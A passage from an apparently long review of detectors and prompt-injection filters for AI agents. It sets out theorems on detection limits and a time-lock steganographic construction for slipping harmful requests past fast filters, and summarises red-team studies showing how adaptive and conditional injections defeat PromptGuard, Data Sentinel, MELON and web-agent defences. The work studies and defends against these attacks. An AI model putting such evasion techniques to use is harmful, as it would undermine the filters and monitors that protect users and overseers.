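| CIFAR-10 | Lee and colleagues (2018) | 20/255 M | 81% | 59% |
| CIFAR-10 | Li and colleagues (2019) | 26/255 M | 80% | 44% |
| ImageNet | Xu and colleagues (2018) | 1.0 E | 67% | 54% |
| ImageNet | Ma and Liu (2019) | 2/255 M | 68% | 55% |
| ImageNet | Jha and colleagues (2019) | 2/255 M | 30% | 55% |
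| ImageNet | Hendrycks and Gimpel | 10/255 M | 76% | 30% |
| ImageNet | Yu and colleagues (2019) | 26/255 M | 7% | 5% |

For 12 of the 14 detectors, the claim implies a classifier better than any then known. Tramèr calls the implied classifiers far superior. That is fair for nine of them, which exceed the best known classifier by more than ten percentage points, but the other three exceed it by seven points or less. The claim by Raghuram and colleagues for digits can be refuted without a theorem, because a change of length 8.9 is larger than the average distance between a digit and the nearest digit of another class. An attacker could often submit a real picture of the other digit.

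Passing the check is not evidence that a detector is robust. Roth and colleagues' noise test passed easily, with 66% compared with 79%, yet later attacks reduced its detection rate to 0%. The word "claimed" is also somewhat unfair, because many of the figures came from static tests and Tramèr treats them as estimates of the worst case. A designer who said only that a detector catches particular attacks did not make the claim the table implies.

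### Classifiers since 2022

New detectors must meet a higher standard as classifiers improve. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, the best robust accuracy was 71% when *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) appeared, and the most robust model in Bunzel's 2026 list reaches 75.28%. The 2024 study fitted formulas that predict robust accuracy from training resources, and the predicted accuracy levels off near 90% even with unlimited computing. In its small test with human volunteers, the original label no longer suited roughly 10% of the attacked pictures. The budget therefore sometimes lets the attacker change what the picture shows, which explains part of the gap between current robust accuracy and 100%.

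These figures make it possible to apply Tramèr's check to RADAR, the detector that Lapid and colleagues trained on adaptive attacks. At a budget of 16/255, they reported an average attack success rate of at most 2% with 5% false positives. By Tramèr's bound, this implies a classifier whose robust accuracy at 8/255 is 93% minus the ordinary error rate of RADAR's classifier. If RADAR's classifier were only as accurate as Carlini and Wagner's from 2017, which labelled 91.5% of unaltered pictures correctly, the implied robust accuracy would be 84.5%, about nine points above the best known. This is another reason to suspect that the attacks on RADAR stalled.

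### What the check assumes

The check relies on the unproved assumption that a slow classifier could not be much more robust than the fast ones in use. If that assumption is false, a detector might be as good as its designer believes, and the theorem would give no reason to doubt it.

Tramèr gives several reasons to doubt that extra computing would make classifiers more robust. Schmidt and colleagues (2018) proved for an artificial task that robust classification needs more training data than ordinary classification, however much computing power is available. Adversarially trained networks can already label all their CIFAR-10 training pictures correctly under attack, so the difficulty seems to lie in generalising from limited data. Tramèr's construction also uses its extra computing only after training, which presumably helps less than unlimited computing during training would. Finally, Tramèr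 presumes that people recognise slightly altered pictures correctly, which would mean that a fast robust method exists for natural images, although cryptographers have designed artificial tasks on which only slow classifiers can be robust.

*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) compared 36 vision models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. Ten times more data lowered the attack success rate by 3.2% on average, and a model ten times larger lowered it by 13.4%. Some models trained on carefully selected images did better than others trained on far more images. Since larger models need more computing, these results weaken the case that data is the main constraint. However, a larger network is still very different from an exhaustive search around each picture.

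Rejection can still be useful despite the theorem. *Two Heads are Actually Better than One* (2023) applies the theorem to classifiers that can both reject inputs and adapt to the test inputs before labelling them. The analysis shows that such classifiers can learn to be robust from fewer examples, and it led to a practical training method.

A second limitation is that the proof needs a distance that obeys the triangle inequality, which even some attacks on images lack. For example, an attacker who sticks a printed patch on an object may change the covered pixels completely, and the usual measure of a patch's size, the number of adjoining pixels it covers, does not obey the inequality.

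Distances between texts, such as the number of changed words, don't describe what a prompt injector can do. The attacker can write an entirely new message, and adding the single word "not" can reverse an instruction's meaning. The distance between two courses of action by an AI agent is even harder to define, and a scheming agent has no harmless original that it must stay close to. Tramèr's theorem therefore gives no figure for how well an injection filter or a monitor could work.

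### Detection and mitigation without a distance

Gluch and Goldwasser (2025), in *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning*, dispense with distance and let the attacker submit any input at all. They limit the attacker's resources instead. Their model of a defence has three rounds:

1. A trainer produces a model f and gives it to the attacker. The trainer may also leave private notes for the defender.
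2. The attacker sends a batch of inputs.
3. The defender responds.

In defence by detection, the defender either accepts the batch or flags it. In defence by mitigation, the defender also answers the inputs, and its answers may differ from f's. Both require that f make few errors on ordinary inputs and that the defender rarely flag ordinary batches. Detection succeeds if, with high probability, f has answered nearly every input correctly in any batch the defender accepts. Mitigation succeeds if the same is true of the defender's answers. Each party's running time may grow only polynomially with the size of the problem, and Gluch and Goldwasser measure each party's resources by the number of training examples it draws.

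For classification, where each input has one right label, they proved that a detecting defender exists if and only if a mitigating one does. A detecting defender becomes a mitigating one by returning f's answers along with the flag. In the other direction, the new detector runs the mitigating defender, compares its answers with f's, and flags the batch if they differ too often.

Suppose the permitted error rate is 1%, and the detector flags any batch on which more than 4% of the answers differ. On an ordinary batch, f and the mitigating defender will each very probably be wrong on at most 2% of inputs. They can then disagree on at most 4%, so false alarms are rare. Suppose an attacker finds a batch on which f is wrong more than 7% of the time. If the detector misses it, the answers differ on at most 4% of inputs, so the mitigating defender must be wrong on more than 3%, which is unlikely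 if the mitigation works. The detector therefore catches nearly all such batches, though its error rates are somewhat worse than those of the defence it was built from.

Unlike Tramèr's theorem, this result needs no search, so the new defence is about as fast as the old one. But the result is weaker because a mitigating defender may still flag a batch, whereas Tramèr's classifier has to answer every input. The equivalence therefore doesn't show that detecting an attack is as hard as answering correctly every time.

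### Where generation differs

The argument fails for systems that generate text, because a question can have many right answers. Two good models will often answer differently, so disagreement is no longer evidence that one of them is wrong. Gluch and Goldwasser designed a generative task for which they proved that mitigation is possible but detection is not.

Every question in this task has a difficulty level k. A correct answer is another valid question, at a level of at least k + √k, rounded down. Writing a question at level k requires k different unforgeable digital signatures. Each training example supplies only one, so a model trained on K examples cannot get much beyond level K. Each question includes a short cryptographic proof that its author had enough signatures, without revealing them. Half of all questions are encrypted with a scheme that lets a model compute an encrypted answer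 without reading the question.

The attacker starts with an easy question and feeds each of the model's answers back to it as the next question. With K = 10,000, the attacker reaches a question too hard for the model after roughly 200 rounds, then encrypts this question and submits it. Half the time, the attacker sends an ordinary unencrypted question instead, to match the usual mix. A detector that recognised the hard question would have broken the encryption, so no efficient detector can recognise it, even with many more training examples than the model had. The attacker needs only a handful of examples.

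The trainer might have hidden a stronger ability in f that works only on encrypted questions, so the attacker has to test f on encrypted questions and read the results. Gluch and Goldwasser use a form of encryption with a separate key for each of a vast number of identities. Ordinary examples come with keys for a few random identities. The attacker encrypts the hard question under an identity whose key it has and the defender almost certainly lacks.

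A mitigating defender avoids the problem by having slightly more information than is in the model it gave away. After receiving the question, it draws additional examples, their number proportional to √K, and combines their signatures with those in its private notes. It can then answer every question that the attacker could have obtained from f, without having to decide which questions are hostile.

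This result assumes that the encryption scheme is secure, that the short proofs are sound and reveal nothing else, and that nobody can forge signatures. It also assumes an honest trainer, since a dishonest one could plant an undetectable backdoor. The theorem establishes that one artificial task exists, but it doesn't show that answering questions or writing code has the same structure. Any successful detector also gives a mitigating defence, so mitigation is never harder than detection, but the theorem doesn't show how often mitigation is possible where detection is not.

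The result also depends on there being only one exchange. If the attacker could see the stronger answers and feed them back, it could exceed the defender's reserve, unless the defender kept drawing new examples. A service that answers many queries gives attackers this kind of feedback.

Gluch and Goldwasser also show that mitigation is impossible exactly when some attack on f transfers to models trained with the defender's additional data. Their artificial task has an attack that works on every model trained on K examples, but no attack that transfers to models trained on slightly more. In 2017, by contrast, attacks on one image classifier usually fooled others trained on similar data, so there is no sign that a defender could protect an image classifier just by holding back a little training data.

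### Filters with less computing power than the model

A filter that reads every prompt has to use little compute, so it will often be much smaller than the model it protects. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball et al., 2025) proves that this difference alone can make a filter fail. For any language model, the paper constructs a modified version that behaves the same on almost all ordinary prompts. An attacker can send this version harmful requests in prompts that no sufficiently fast filter can distinguish from ordinary ones.

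The construction relies on a time-lock puzzle, a calculation that takes a set amount of time however many computers work on it. The attacker multiplies two secret prime numbers to get n, picks a random number r, and computes

s = r^(2^t) mod n

where "mod n" means the remainder after division by n. Someone who doesn't know the primes has to square r again and again, t times in a row. The attacker, who knows them, can first reduce the exponent 2^t to its remainder after division by (p − 1)(q − 1). With p = 7, q = 11, r = 2 and t = 10, the slow route takes ten squarings. The shortcut reduces 1,024 to 4, and 2⁴ gives the answer, 16, at once. With realistic numbers, the attacker can choose t so that the model has time to solve the puzzle and the filter doesn't.

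The attacker uses s to encrypt the harmful request, then joins the puzzle and the encrypted request into one string of bits that looks random. Finally, the attacker hides this string in an innocent prompt. A language model writes by choosing each next word at random, according to probabilities it has calculated. If "please" and "kindly" are equally likely, one random bit determines which is used. The attacker has a model write an ordinary prompt but supplies the string in place of the random bits. Because the string looks random, the prompt looks like any other prompt from that model.

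The modified model reverses these steps. It works out which bits would have produced the prompt, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and carries it out. If the prompt doesn't decode to a harmful request, as is the case for almost all ordinary prompts, the model answers it normally.

The formal theorem applies to filters whose running time stays below a certain power of t, which is smaller than t itself. Such a filter may do very slightly better than guessing, but its advantage shrinks as the numbers in the puzzle grow. The hidden message is short because it only has to identify one request from a list of harmful ones that the modified model already has.

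More computing power doesn't always help the filter. If the attacker and the modified model share a secret key, they don't need the puzzle, and the prompts pass every polynomial-time filter, including filters more powerful than the model. The same is true if the model has published an encryption key and kept the matching decryption key secret. In both cases, the model cooperates with the attacker from the start.

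Ball and colleagues proved a similar theorem for filters that read a model's outputs. They represent harm by a function that scores each output, and neither the model nor the filter can consult this function while running. For any model, they construct a modified model and a modified harm function. The filter can't distinguish the new outputs from the old ones, but some of the new outputs contain a time-locked message that the harm function decodes and scores as harmful. Here the puzzle that locks the message can be hard enough to defeat even a filter with far more time than the model. The theorem thus covers harm that appears only after decoding, such as dangerous instructions hidden in an innocuous letter, and not harm that a fast reader could see.

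All of these results depend on unproved cryptographic assumptions, except the simplest shared-key version, which hides a single prompt. The puzzle relies on the assumption that nobody can speed up repeated squaring without knowing the primes. A large quantum computer could find the primes and break the puzzle. Other puzzles might resist quantum computers, but Ball and colleagues leave open whether their proof works with those puzzles.

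They conclude that filters outside a model cannot make it safe and that an aligned system's intelligence cannot be separated from its judgment. This is broader than what they proved, which is that there are some models no fast filter can protect. Their modified models contain a purpose-built decoder, and the proof gives no reason to think that ordinary training produces one. A capable model may still have a milder advantage over a small filter, such as understanding a code or an obscure language that the filter cannot read.

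The theorems on prompts also apply only to filters that judge a prompt before the model processes it. The modified model has to decode the harmful request before acting on it, so a probe that reads the model's internal states at that point might find the decoded request without solving the puzzle itself.

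## Prompt-injection filters

Most prompt-injection filters in use today are small language models that developers have retrained as classifiers. Attackers have gotten past them with ordinary sentences found by trial and error, without time-locked messages or secret keys.

### How a filter is built and where it sits

An AI agent calls tools, such as functions that fetch or send an email. A tool's output joins the user's request in one stream of text, and current models do not perfectly separate the instructions they should follow from the material they should only read. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) calls an injection indirect when it arrives in a tool's output. In a direct injection, the user is the attacker. Jailbreaks, which try to make a model break its developer's safety rules, are direct injections.

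A filter usually scores a tool's output before the agent reads it. If the score exceeds a threshold, the system withholds the text or stops the task. Some systems instead place the filter after the model, to check its answer. Neither placement requires changing the model, which is much of the appeal.

According to *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), the developers of three well-known filters (Protect AI's detector, Meta's PromptGuard and the academic PIGuard) used nearly the same method. They took a version of BERT, an older and much smaller kind of language model, and trained it further on a mixture of harmless text and known attacks. The PromptGuard model tested in the paper has 86 million parameters. Google's Model Armor does the same job, but its design is not public.

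These filters are fast. *PIShield* (Zou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports about 0.012 seconds per text for Protect AI and PromptGuard, and about one second for PromptArmor, which asks a full language model to look for injections. But small classifiers can read only a limited length of text, so Zou and colleagues cut long documents into segments and counted a document as hostile if the filter flagged any segment. False alarms accumulate under this rule. If a filter wrongly flags 1% of segments, independently of each other, it will flag about 39% of harmless documents with 50 segments. In their tests, Protect AI wrongly flagged 1% of texts in three of the four collections of short texts, but 13% and 22% in the two collections of long documents.

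### How text differs from images

Gradients are a poor guide to changing text, because the attacker has to swap whole tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model reads. GCG, the best-known gradient attack on text, tries 512 replacements at each of 500 steps to find a 20-token string. Nasr and colleagues still consider gradient attacks on language models unreliable and recommend searching over whole texts.

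Attackers also find it harder to measure progress. When attacking an image classifier, they can track the target class's raw score as it rises, but an injected agent either sends the stolen data or doesn't. Shi and colleagues faced this problem when they adapted a jailbreak attack that used a language model to grade each reply. The grades did not help because success was all or nothing, so the team replaced them with edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn the agent's reply into the intended tool call. An injection that produces the right call with the wrong contents then counts as a near miss, which the attacker can refine.

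Prompt-injection filters differ most from adversarial-example detectors in what they must recognise. A small change to a picture rarely alters what it shows, but whether an instruction is hostile depends on who wrote it and what the user wants. A request to forward an invoice to another address might come from a thief or, in the same words, from a colleague whom the user has asked the agent to help. A filter that reads only the email can't tell these cases apart. Zou and colleagues acknowledge that their detector may flag legitimate instructions in a document, and say that the boundary between legitimate and hostile instructions is often ambiguous.

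### Google's tests of Gemini

Shi and colleagues at Google DeepMind built a system that continually attacks successive versions of Gemini. In a typical test, the user has mentioned a passport number earlier in the conversation and now asks for a summary of the latest email. The attacker wrote that email and wants the agent to send the number to an outside address. The attacker doesn't know the number or the conversation, so one injection has to work across many conversations. For each scenario, the researchers used 2,000 invented conversations and measured the attack's success on 500 that they had held out while developing it.

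They automated four attacks:

- Actor-Critic has one language model propose injections and another suggest improvements, based on the probability that the target makes the desired tool call.
- Beam Search adds random tokens to a simple injection and keeps those that raise this probability.
- Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP) sees only the target's replies and uses edit distance.
- Linear Generation rewrites injections that have already worked, mainly to produce training data.

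In every scenario, at least one of the first three attacks succeeded against Gemini 2.0 without defences in more than 70% of the test conversations. TAP's success rate was close to 100% in nearly every scenario. These figures are for the model alone, and the public product has further safeguards.

Shi and colleagues then tested added defences against fixed attacks, followed by adaptive ones. They report that attacks with small, subtle changes got past many defences that had done well against the fixed set. They also found that models which follow instructions better are in some cases easier to attack, because an injection is itself an instruction. For Gemini 2.5, they trained the model itself on injections. This made it harder to attack and did not noticeably reduce its other abilities. They do not consider this training sufficient alone and recommend defences at every level of the system.

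### Twelve defences and four kinds of attacker

The broadest test so far came in October 2025, from researchers at several institutions including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Nasr and colleagues attacked twelve published defences, most of whose designers had reported attack success rates near zero. Three defences add wording to the model's prompt, three retrain the model, four are filters, and two are detectors that rely on a secret. The attackers had ample computing power, because the aim was to find out whether each defence worked, not how much it would cost to break. For each defence, Nasr and colleagues chose the attacks they thought most likely to succeed from four kinds:

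- The gradient attacker used GCG, against only one defence.
- The reinforcement-learning attacker was a language model that wrote an injection, read the system's response and a score, and tried again, five times per session. It had 32 sessions per example, or 160 attempts, and training adjusted its weights towards whatever had scored well. It was also given the method section of the paper that described the defence.
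- The search attacker kept a pool of injections and had Gemini 2.5 Pro write variations on the promising ones. Another model rated each attempt from 1 to 10. Against filters, the attacker also received the filter's confidence score and verdict. It could make up to 800 queries per scenario.
- The human attackers were more than 500 contestants competing for $20,000 in prizes. They could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls, but did not know which defence, if any, was present.

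Nasr and colleagues ran most of their injection tests on 80 scenarios from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent handles simulated email, chat and travel bookings. The prompt-based defences included Spotlighting, which uses special symbols to separate trusted text from untrusted text, and Prompt Sandwiching, which repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting. The search attack succeeded at least 95% of the time against both defences on three of four models. Retraining on known attacks did no better. MetaSecAlign, which was trained this way, had a reported attack success rate of 2%, which rose to 96% in these tests.

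The next table gives the results for the four filters and MELON, one of the secret-based detectors. The agent runs on Gemini 2.5 Pro, except in the column for the smaller model GPT-5 Mini. The fixed attack is a standard AgentDojo template.

| Defence | Fixed attack | Search attack | Median queries to first success | User tasks completed | Search attack, GPT-5 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% | 75% |
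| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% | 75% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39% | 81% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 | 59% | 56% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% | 49% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 20 | 58% | 71% |

PromptGuard and Model Armor barely reduced the success of even the fixed attack. PIGuard stopped it entirely and also resisted the search best, but the agent completed only 39% of its users' tasks with PIGuard, compared with 74% without a filter. Nasr and colleagues doubt that PIGuard would keep its modest robustness if tuned to an acceptable false positive rate. PromptGuard, which stopped very little, did not substantially harm the agent's usefulness, although they write that all the filters did.

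The fixed attack is also a poor test because it never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, even without a defence. The undefended model would have looked perfectly safe in a static test, but the search attack succeeded against it 75% of the time. With Protect AI's filter added, the search attack succeeded 81% of the time. This is not a sign that the filter helped the attacker, since Nasr and colleagues had to leave out some scenarios for Protect AI, and with only 80 scenarios the difference could be due to chance.

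The filters did make attackers work harder. The median successful attack on Gemini 2.5 Pro took 21 to 46 queries with a filter and 13 without one. But even 46 queries is far fewer than the hundreds that attacks on image classifiers usually need. The published examples of successful injections are mostly in plain English and resemble routine office notices, which a classifier trained on blatant attacks is unlikely to flag.

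Giving the attacker the filter's confidence score is realistic for Protect AI, PromptGuard and PIGuard, because anyone can download these models and run them privately. The contestants had no such scores and still produced hundreds of successful injections against filters.

### Detectors that keep a secret

Two of the twelve defences assume that the attacker lacks a particular piece of information. Before the agent reads any untrusted text, Data Sentinel passes it to a separate language model with an instruction to repeat a secret key and ignore the text that follows. If the model repeats the key, the text has not taken control of it and counts as safe. Otherwise, the system flags the text. The Data Sentinel paper reports that this model, trained against simulated attackers, caught almost every attack, including those made with GCG.

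Nasr and colleagues attacked it with reinforcement learning. The target model had to do one classification task, such as judging the sentiment of a text, and the attacker had to make it do another, such as recognising spam. The attacker was rewarded for text that led the target to the attacker's answer, and for text after which the detector's model would still repeat the key. Almost all early attempts failed. Partway through training, the attacker found a few texts that partly worked and quickly improved them. The final attack got past the detector in every case, and the target did the attacker's task with more than 80% accuracy, about the same as with no defence.

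The successful text redefines the task's terms so that carrying out the task gives the attacker's answer. Because it doesn't tell the model to abandon the task, the model can still repeat the key when asked, and the attacker doesn't need to learn the key. The detector was checking whether the model had been distracted from everything else, which is one side effect of crude injections.

MELON runs the agent twice, once normally and once with the user's request replaced by a harmless request to summarise the tool outputs. If both runs make the same tool call, the call must have come from the tool outputs, so MELON flags an injection. The search attack succeeded 76% of the time on Llama 3.3 70B without using any knowledge of MELON, because some injections happened to work only in the normal run. The success rate rose to 95% when Nasr and colleagues gave the attacker full knowledge of the method.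 The attacker soon discovered conditional injections, which tell the agent to make the attacker's tool call during the user's task but behave harmlessly during a summary.

### People compared with automated search

Nasr and colleagues could compare the contestants with the search attack in 29 combinations of scenario, model and defence. At least one contestant succeeded in every combination, whereas the search attack succeeded in 69% of them. The contestants together also needed fewer queries.

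This compares a crowd of up to 500 people per scenario with a single run of a search program whose results varied a lot from run to run. Only three contestants attempted all 29 combinations. The best succeeded in 75% of them, and the search beat the other two. So a good human attacker and the 2025 search were roughly equal, and the crowd's advantage came largely from its size and variety.

The success rates per submission are harder to interpret. Against an agent running on Gemini 2.5 Flash, 9.3% of submissions succeeded without a filter and 23.8% with PromptGuard. Contestants earned more points for shorter injections, so many probably kept submitting variations of one that already worked. MELON had a clearer effect, reducing the rate from 11.1% to 0.4% on Gemini 2.5 Pro with extended reasoning. It worked much better against the contestants, who did not know it was there, than against the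 informed search.

### Tests of web agents in 2026

Researchers still publish static tests. *PIDS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark covering Protect AI's detector and PromptGuard 2, assumes an attacker who chooses from six fixed types of injection and gets no feedback from the detector.

*Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong et al., 2026) studies agents that operate websites by looking at screenshots and, in some cases, the page's code. The attacker controls a pop-up that looks like a routine notice, such as a request to sign in again. Its button starts a download or leads to a page that collects a password or a permission. The button's destination appears in the page's code but not in the screenshot.

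Zhang and colleagues first tried fixed pop-ups, then let a language model revise their wording and appearance for up to ten rounds. The attacker had a description of each defence and saw its responses, but not its parameters. Average success was about 92% for both kinds of agent, over 10 defence configurations for one and 11 for the other. The fixed pop-ups had already succeeded about 80% of the time on average, and three of the detectors had never raised an alarm, so most of the 92% was not due to the adaptation. Several of the defences had reduced success to nearly zero against older pop-ups that stated the malicious request openly, but they failed when the request looked ordinary.

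The effect of adaptation is clearest for the few defences that had stopped the fixed pop-ups. The table covers agents that see only screenshots.

| Defence | Method | Fixed pop-ups | Adapted pop-ups |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 92.0% | – |
| SnapGuard | Checks the screenshot's visual complexity and wording | 24.3% | 78.3% |
| In-Context Defense | Shows the agent examples of cautious reasoning | 36.9% | 69.8% |
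| DeAction | Checks each proposed action against the user's task | 60.9% | 88.3% |

Nearly all of SnapGuard's alarms came from its complexity check. Plain borders and sparse pages triggered this check, and the attacker could change the background. This resembles the 2017 digit detector that in effect checked for blank margins.

Zhang and colleagues also retrained a detector called WARD on their attack pages. The attacks' success rate fell from 87–92% to 0%, but the share of harmless pop-ups that WARD flagged rose from about 1% to 39% for one kind of agent and 77% for the other. Retraining seems to have made WARD more likely to flag pop-ups in general, not only malicious ones. The success rates before retraining match those for the fixed pop-ups, so the 0% apparently does not include a new attack adapted to the retrained detector.

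Finally, they took pages that had worked on one agent and tested them on two other agents with the same defences. The average success rate was between 84% and 95%. An attacker who cannot query the target can therefore develop the attack on a different agent.

### Output filtering in application code

Deep, Emmons and colleagues (April 2026) reported in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* that one kind of filter never failed. They put three secrets, including an access token, into the hidden instructions of a chatbot running on Gemini 2.5 Pro. An automated attacker posed as a user and tried to extract the secrets, sending ten messages per round and revising its messages based on the replies. Deep and colleagues compared nine configurations, including one with no defence.

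The configuration that screened inputs with both fixed patterns and a language model suffered a critical leak in round 39. Written rules against revealing secrets lasted until round 49. Among the single defences that relied on the model's own judgement, a version of Prompt Sandwiching lasted longest, until round 277. After 25 rounds it had leaked only a fragment of its instructions, so it would have looked nearly perfect in a short test.

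The two configurations that held for all 500 rounds included a check on outputs. Ordinary program code, with no language model involved, blocked any reply that contained a piece of the hidden instructions. In repeated runs, Deep and colleagues counted no leaks in 15,000 attacks. (They describe six runs of 5,000 attacks each, which would make 30,000.)

An output check has an advantage over an input filter. An attacker can phrase a request in endless ways, but the list of secrets is short, and no wording in a prompt can make a text comparison skip a match. Still, the perfect score was almost guaranteed, because the researchers detected leaks by searching for the secrets and for exact phrases from the instructions, which is nearly the same comparison that the filter used to block replies. If the chatbot had spelled out a secret letter by letter or encoded it, both the filter and the scoring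 would have missed it. Deep and colleagues acknowledge this gap. Most of them work for Swept AI, a company that sells such testing and that they recommend in the paper.

The method also works only for secrets that the developer can list in advance. It would not stop an agent from deleting a file or misreporting the contents of an email.

### Designs with better reported results

In *Indirect Prompt Injections*, Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025) used a filter that removes suspicious instructions from a tool's output instead of giving a yes-or-no verdict. The filter, called the Sanitizer, is a language model that receives the user's task along with the output. It lowered the success rate of AgentDojo's fixed attacks from 58% to 0%. Bhagwatkar and colleagues claim perfect security on four benchmarks, although attacks still succeeded 16% of the time on one of them. They attribute those successes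 to the benchmark's scoring.

They then attacked their own defence in three stages, on AgentDojo's chat scenarios. The standard attacks never succeeded. Seven templates that disguise the injection as trustworthy background information succeeded in 12.5% of cases. A language model that used knowledge of the defence and feedback from it succeeded in another 17.5%, for a total of 30%. The same three stages succeeded in 75.5% of cases against PromptArmor. The Sanitizer is clearly stronger than PromptArmor, but the adaptive stage lasted only ten iterations, so a more persistent attacker might well exceed 30%.

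PIShield, the detector by Zou and colleagues, has the best reported resistance to an attacker with full knowledge. A language model computes a list of numbers for each token at each layer. PIShield feeds the last token's list from one middle layer to a linear classifier, which predicts whether the text contains an instruction. In static tests, it wrongly flagged 0.5% of harmless texts and missed 1.4% of injections on average. On the same attacks, Protect AI missed 76% and PIGuard 70%. An older release of PromptGuard missed only 9%, but flagged 40% of harmless texts.

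Zou and colleagues also attacked PIShield themselves. If p is the classifier's probability that a text contains an injection, the attacker lowers

ℓ = −log(1 − p) + λ · ℓ(target)

where ℓ(target) is low when the agent gives the attacker's desired answer. PIShield still missed only 0% to 2% of the attacks. Zou and colleagues suggest that the two goals may contradict each other, because text that works as an instruction also looks like one from inside the model.

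That would be an important result, but the test is too weak to establish it. Zou and colleagues used GCG for 100 steps, a fifth of its original number, on 100 examples from each of four datasets. They fixed λ at 1, although weighted sums with a fixed weight had wasted the attacker's effort against image detectors. They also do not report how often the attacks achieved their second goal, so the attacks may have failed. Data Sentinel's designers had also reported resistance to GCG, but their detector then failed completely against reinforcement learning. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) adapted GCG to HiddenDetect, a jailbreak detector that also reads a model's internal states, and reduced its detection rate to nearly zero.

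No outside team appears to have published an attack aimed at PIShield. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (Gupta and Tembey, 2026) comes closest. It compared PIShield with four other methods, all adapted to two newer models, and separated injections that the model followed from those it ignored. Some of the attacks had been strengthened against the models, but without access to any detector's score. The table gives the area under the ROC curve for PIShield and for Attention Tracker, which measures how far the model's attention shifts from the user's instruction to the untrusted text.

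| Detector | Model | Injections that worked | Injections that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIShield | Qwen | 0.64 | 0.90 |
| PIShield | Gemma | 0.82 | 0.98 |
| Attention Tracker | Qwen | 0.95 | 0.69 |
| Attention Tracker | Gemma | 0.89 | 0.64 |

PIShield was much better at detecting injections that failed than those that succeeded. Gupta and Tembey suggest that a blatant injection is easy both for the detector to recognise and for the model to refuse. A static test that includes many failed injections can therefore make a detector look better than it is. Gupta and Tembey also changed the format of the text given to PIShield, so these figures do not show exactly how the original version would perform.

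The evidence for Attention Tracker is inconclusive. In Zou and colleagues' tests, it flagged 98% to 99% of harmless long documents, and Gupta and Tembey did not attack it adaptively either. They also cite a study in which differences in the texts' length, position or appearance could explain another internal-state detector's near-perfect score.

### Filters as one layer of defence

Filters are worth using because some attackers do not adapt. Many injections copy well-known phrases, and a filter that runs in a hundredth of a second can stop some of them. Nasr and colleagues broke every filter they tried, yet still call filters a useful but limited part of a broader defence. *PI-Hunter* (June 2026), which describes a tool for exposing hidden injections, similarly found that Spotlighting, MELON and PIGuard each blocked some injections but missed many.

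Simple filters may stop fewer attacks than their operators expect, even when the attacks have not been adapted to evade them. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) tested a filter on three collections of attacks that its designers had not used to build it, and found that matching known patterns detects at most 35% to 45% of subtle indirect injections. Better detection often makes the agent less useful. In the AgentDojo tests by Bhagwatkar and colleagues, the benchmark's standard detector cut the success rate of fixed attacks from 58% to 8%, but it also cut the share of tasks the agent completed when nobody was attacking from 83% to 41%.

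Adding more layers helps less than simple multiplication suggests. If two filters each missed 10% of attacks independently, together they would miss 1%. But an adaptive attacker keeps revising a text until it passes both, and Nasr and colleagues report that their attacks still worked against several filters combined. Deep and colleagues got better results from layering. When they combined all their defences except the output check, 23 of 5,000 attacks leaked something, but the worst score was 0.1 on a scale where a single complete secret counts for 0.3. The combination therefore leaked no complete secret in 500 rounds, although each of its parts had failed alone within 277. Layers can evidently make an attack much harder, even if they don't make it impossible.

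That effort matters less if the attacker seldom has to repeat it. Shi and colleagues worry most about injections that work in many contexts, since an attacker can develop one with little effort and use it on many people at once. Everyone who uses a popular product has the same filter, so one successful search may be enough to reach all of them. Developers can retrain a filter when new attacks appear, as Anthropic has done over several rounds with its jailbreak classifiers, but WARD shows that retraining can also make a filter raise many false alarms.

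### Limiting what an injected agent can do

The alternative is to assume that some injections will succeed and to limit the damage. The simplest step is to keep valuable things out of the model's reach. A model cannot reveal a password it has never read, so Deep and colleagues advise developers to leave passwords out of the model's instructions and let separate software use them.

Bhagwatkar and colleagues tested the Minimizer, which strips tool calls of private information that the user's task does not require. It does not check for injections, yet it cut the success rate of AgentDojo's fixed attacks from 58% to 18%. It works mainly against data theft, and it sometimes removed information that the task needed.

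Other systems make the agent choose its actions before it reads anything an attacker could have written. AgentDojo's Tool Filter removes the tools that the user's request does not need. If the user wants a summary of an email, for example, the agent cannot send email. CaMeL goes further by having one model plan the steps from the user's request alone, while another reads the untrusted text but cannot take actions. A separate program runs the plan and enforces rules about which actions are allowed.

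| Defence | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 50% | 58% |
| Tool Filter | 73% | 56% | 7% |
| Sanitizer | 74% | 69% | 0% |
| CaMeL | 54% | 55% | 0% |

These figures are for AgentDojo's fixed attacks, and CaMeL's comes from its designers' own report, so the comparison is approximate. The Sanitizer's 0% rose to 30% once the attacker adapted. CaMeL's 0%, by contrast, does not depend on recognising the attack, so rewording an injection does not let it add steps to the plan. Nasr and colleagues left CaMeL, Tool Filter and similar systems out of their study because the attack would have been certain to fail in most of the study's scenarios.

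The protection covers only tasks the system can plan in advance. If a user asks the agent to read a message and do whatever it says, the plan has to depend on the message, so an attacker who controls the message can influence the plan. Nasr and colleagues suggest testing these systems on such tasks. A fixed plan also does not protect against false content. Zou and colleagues give the example of an attacker who plants text in product reviews to make a summary more favourable. This attack does not require the agent to take any action the user did not request.

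## Anthropic's constitutional classifiers, a defence hardened by repeated attack

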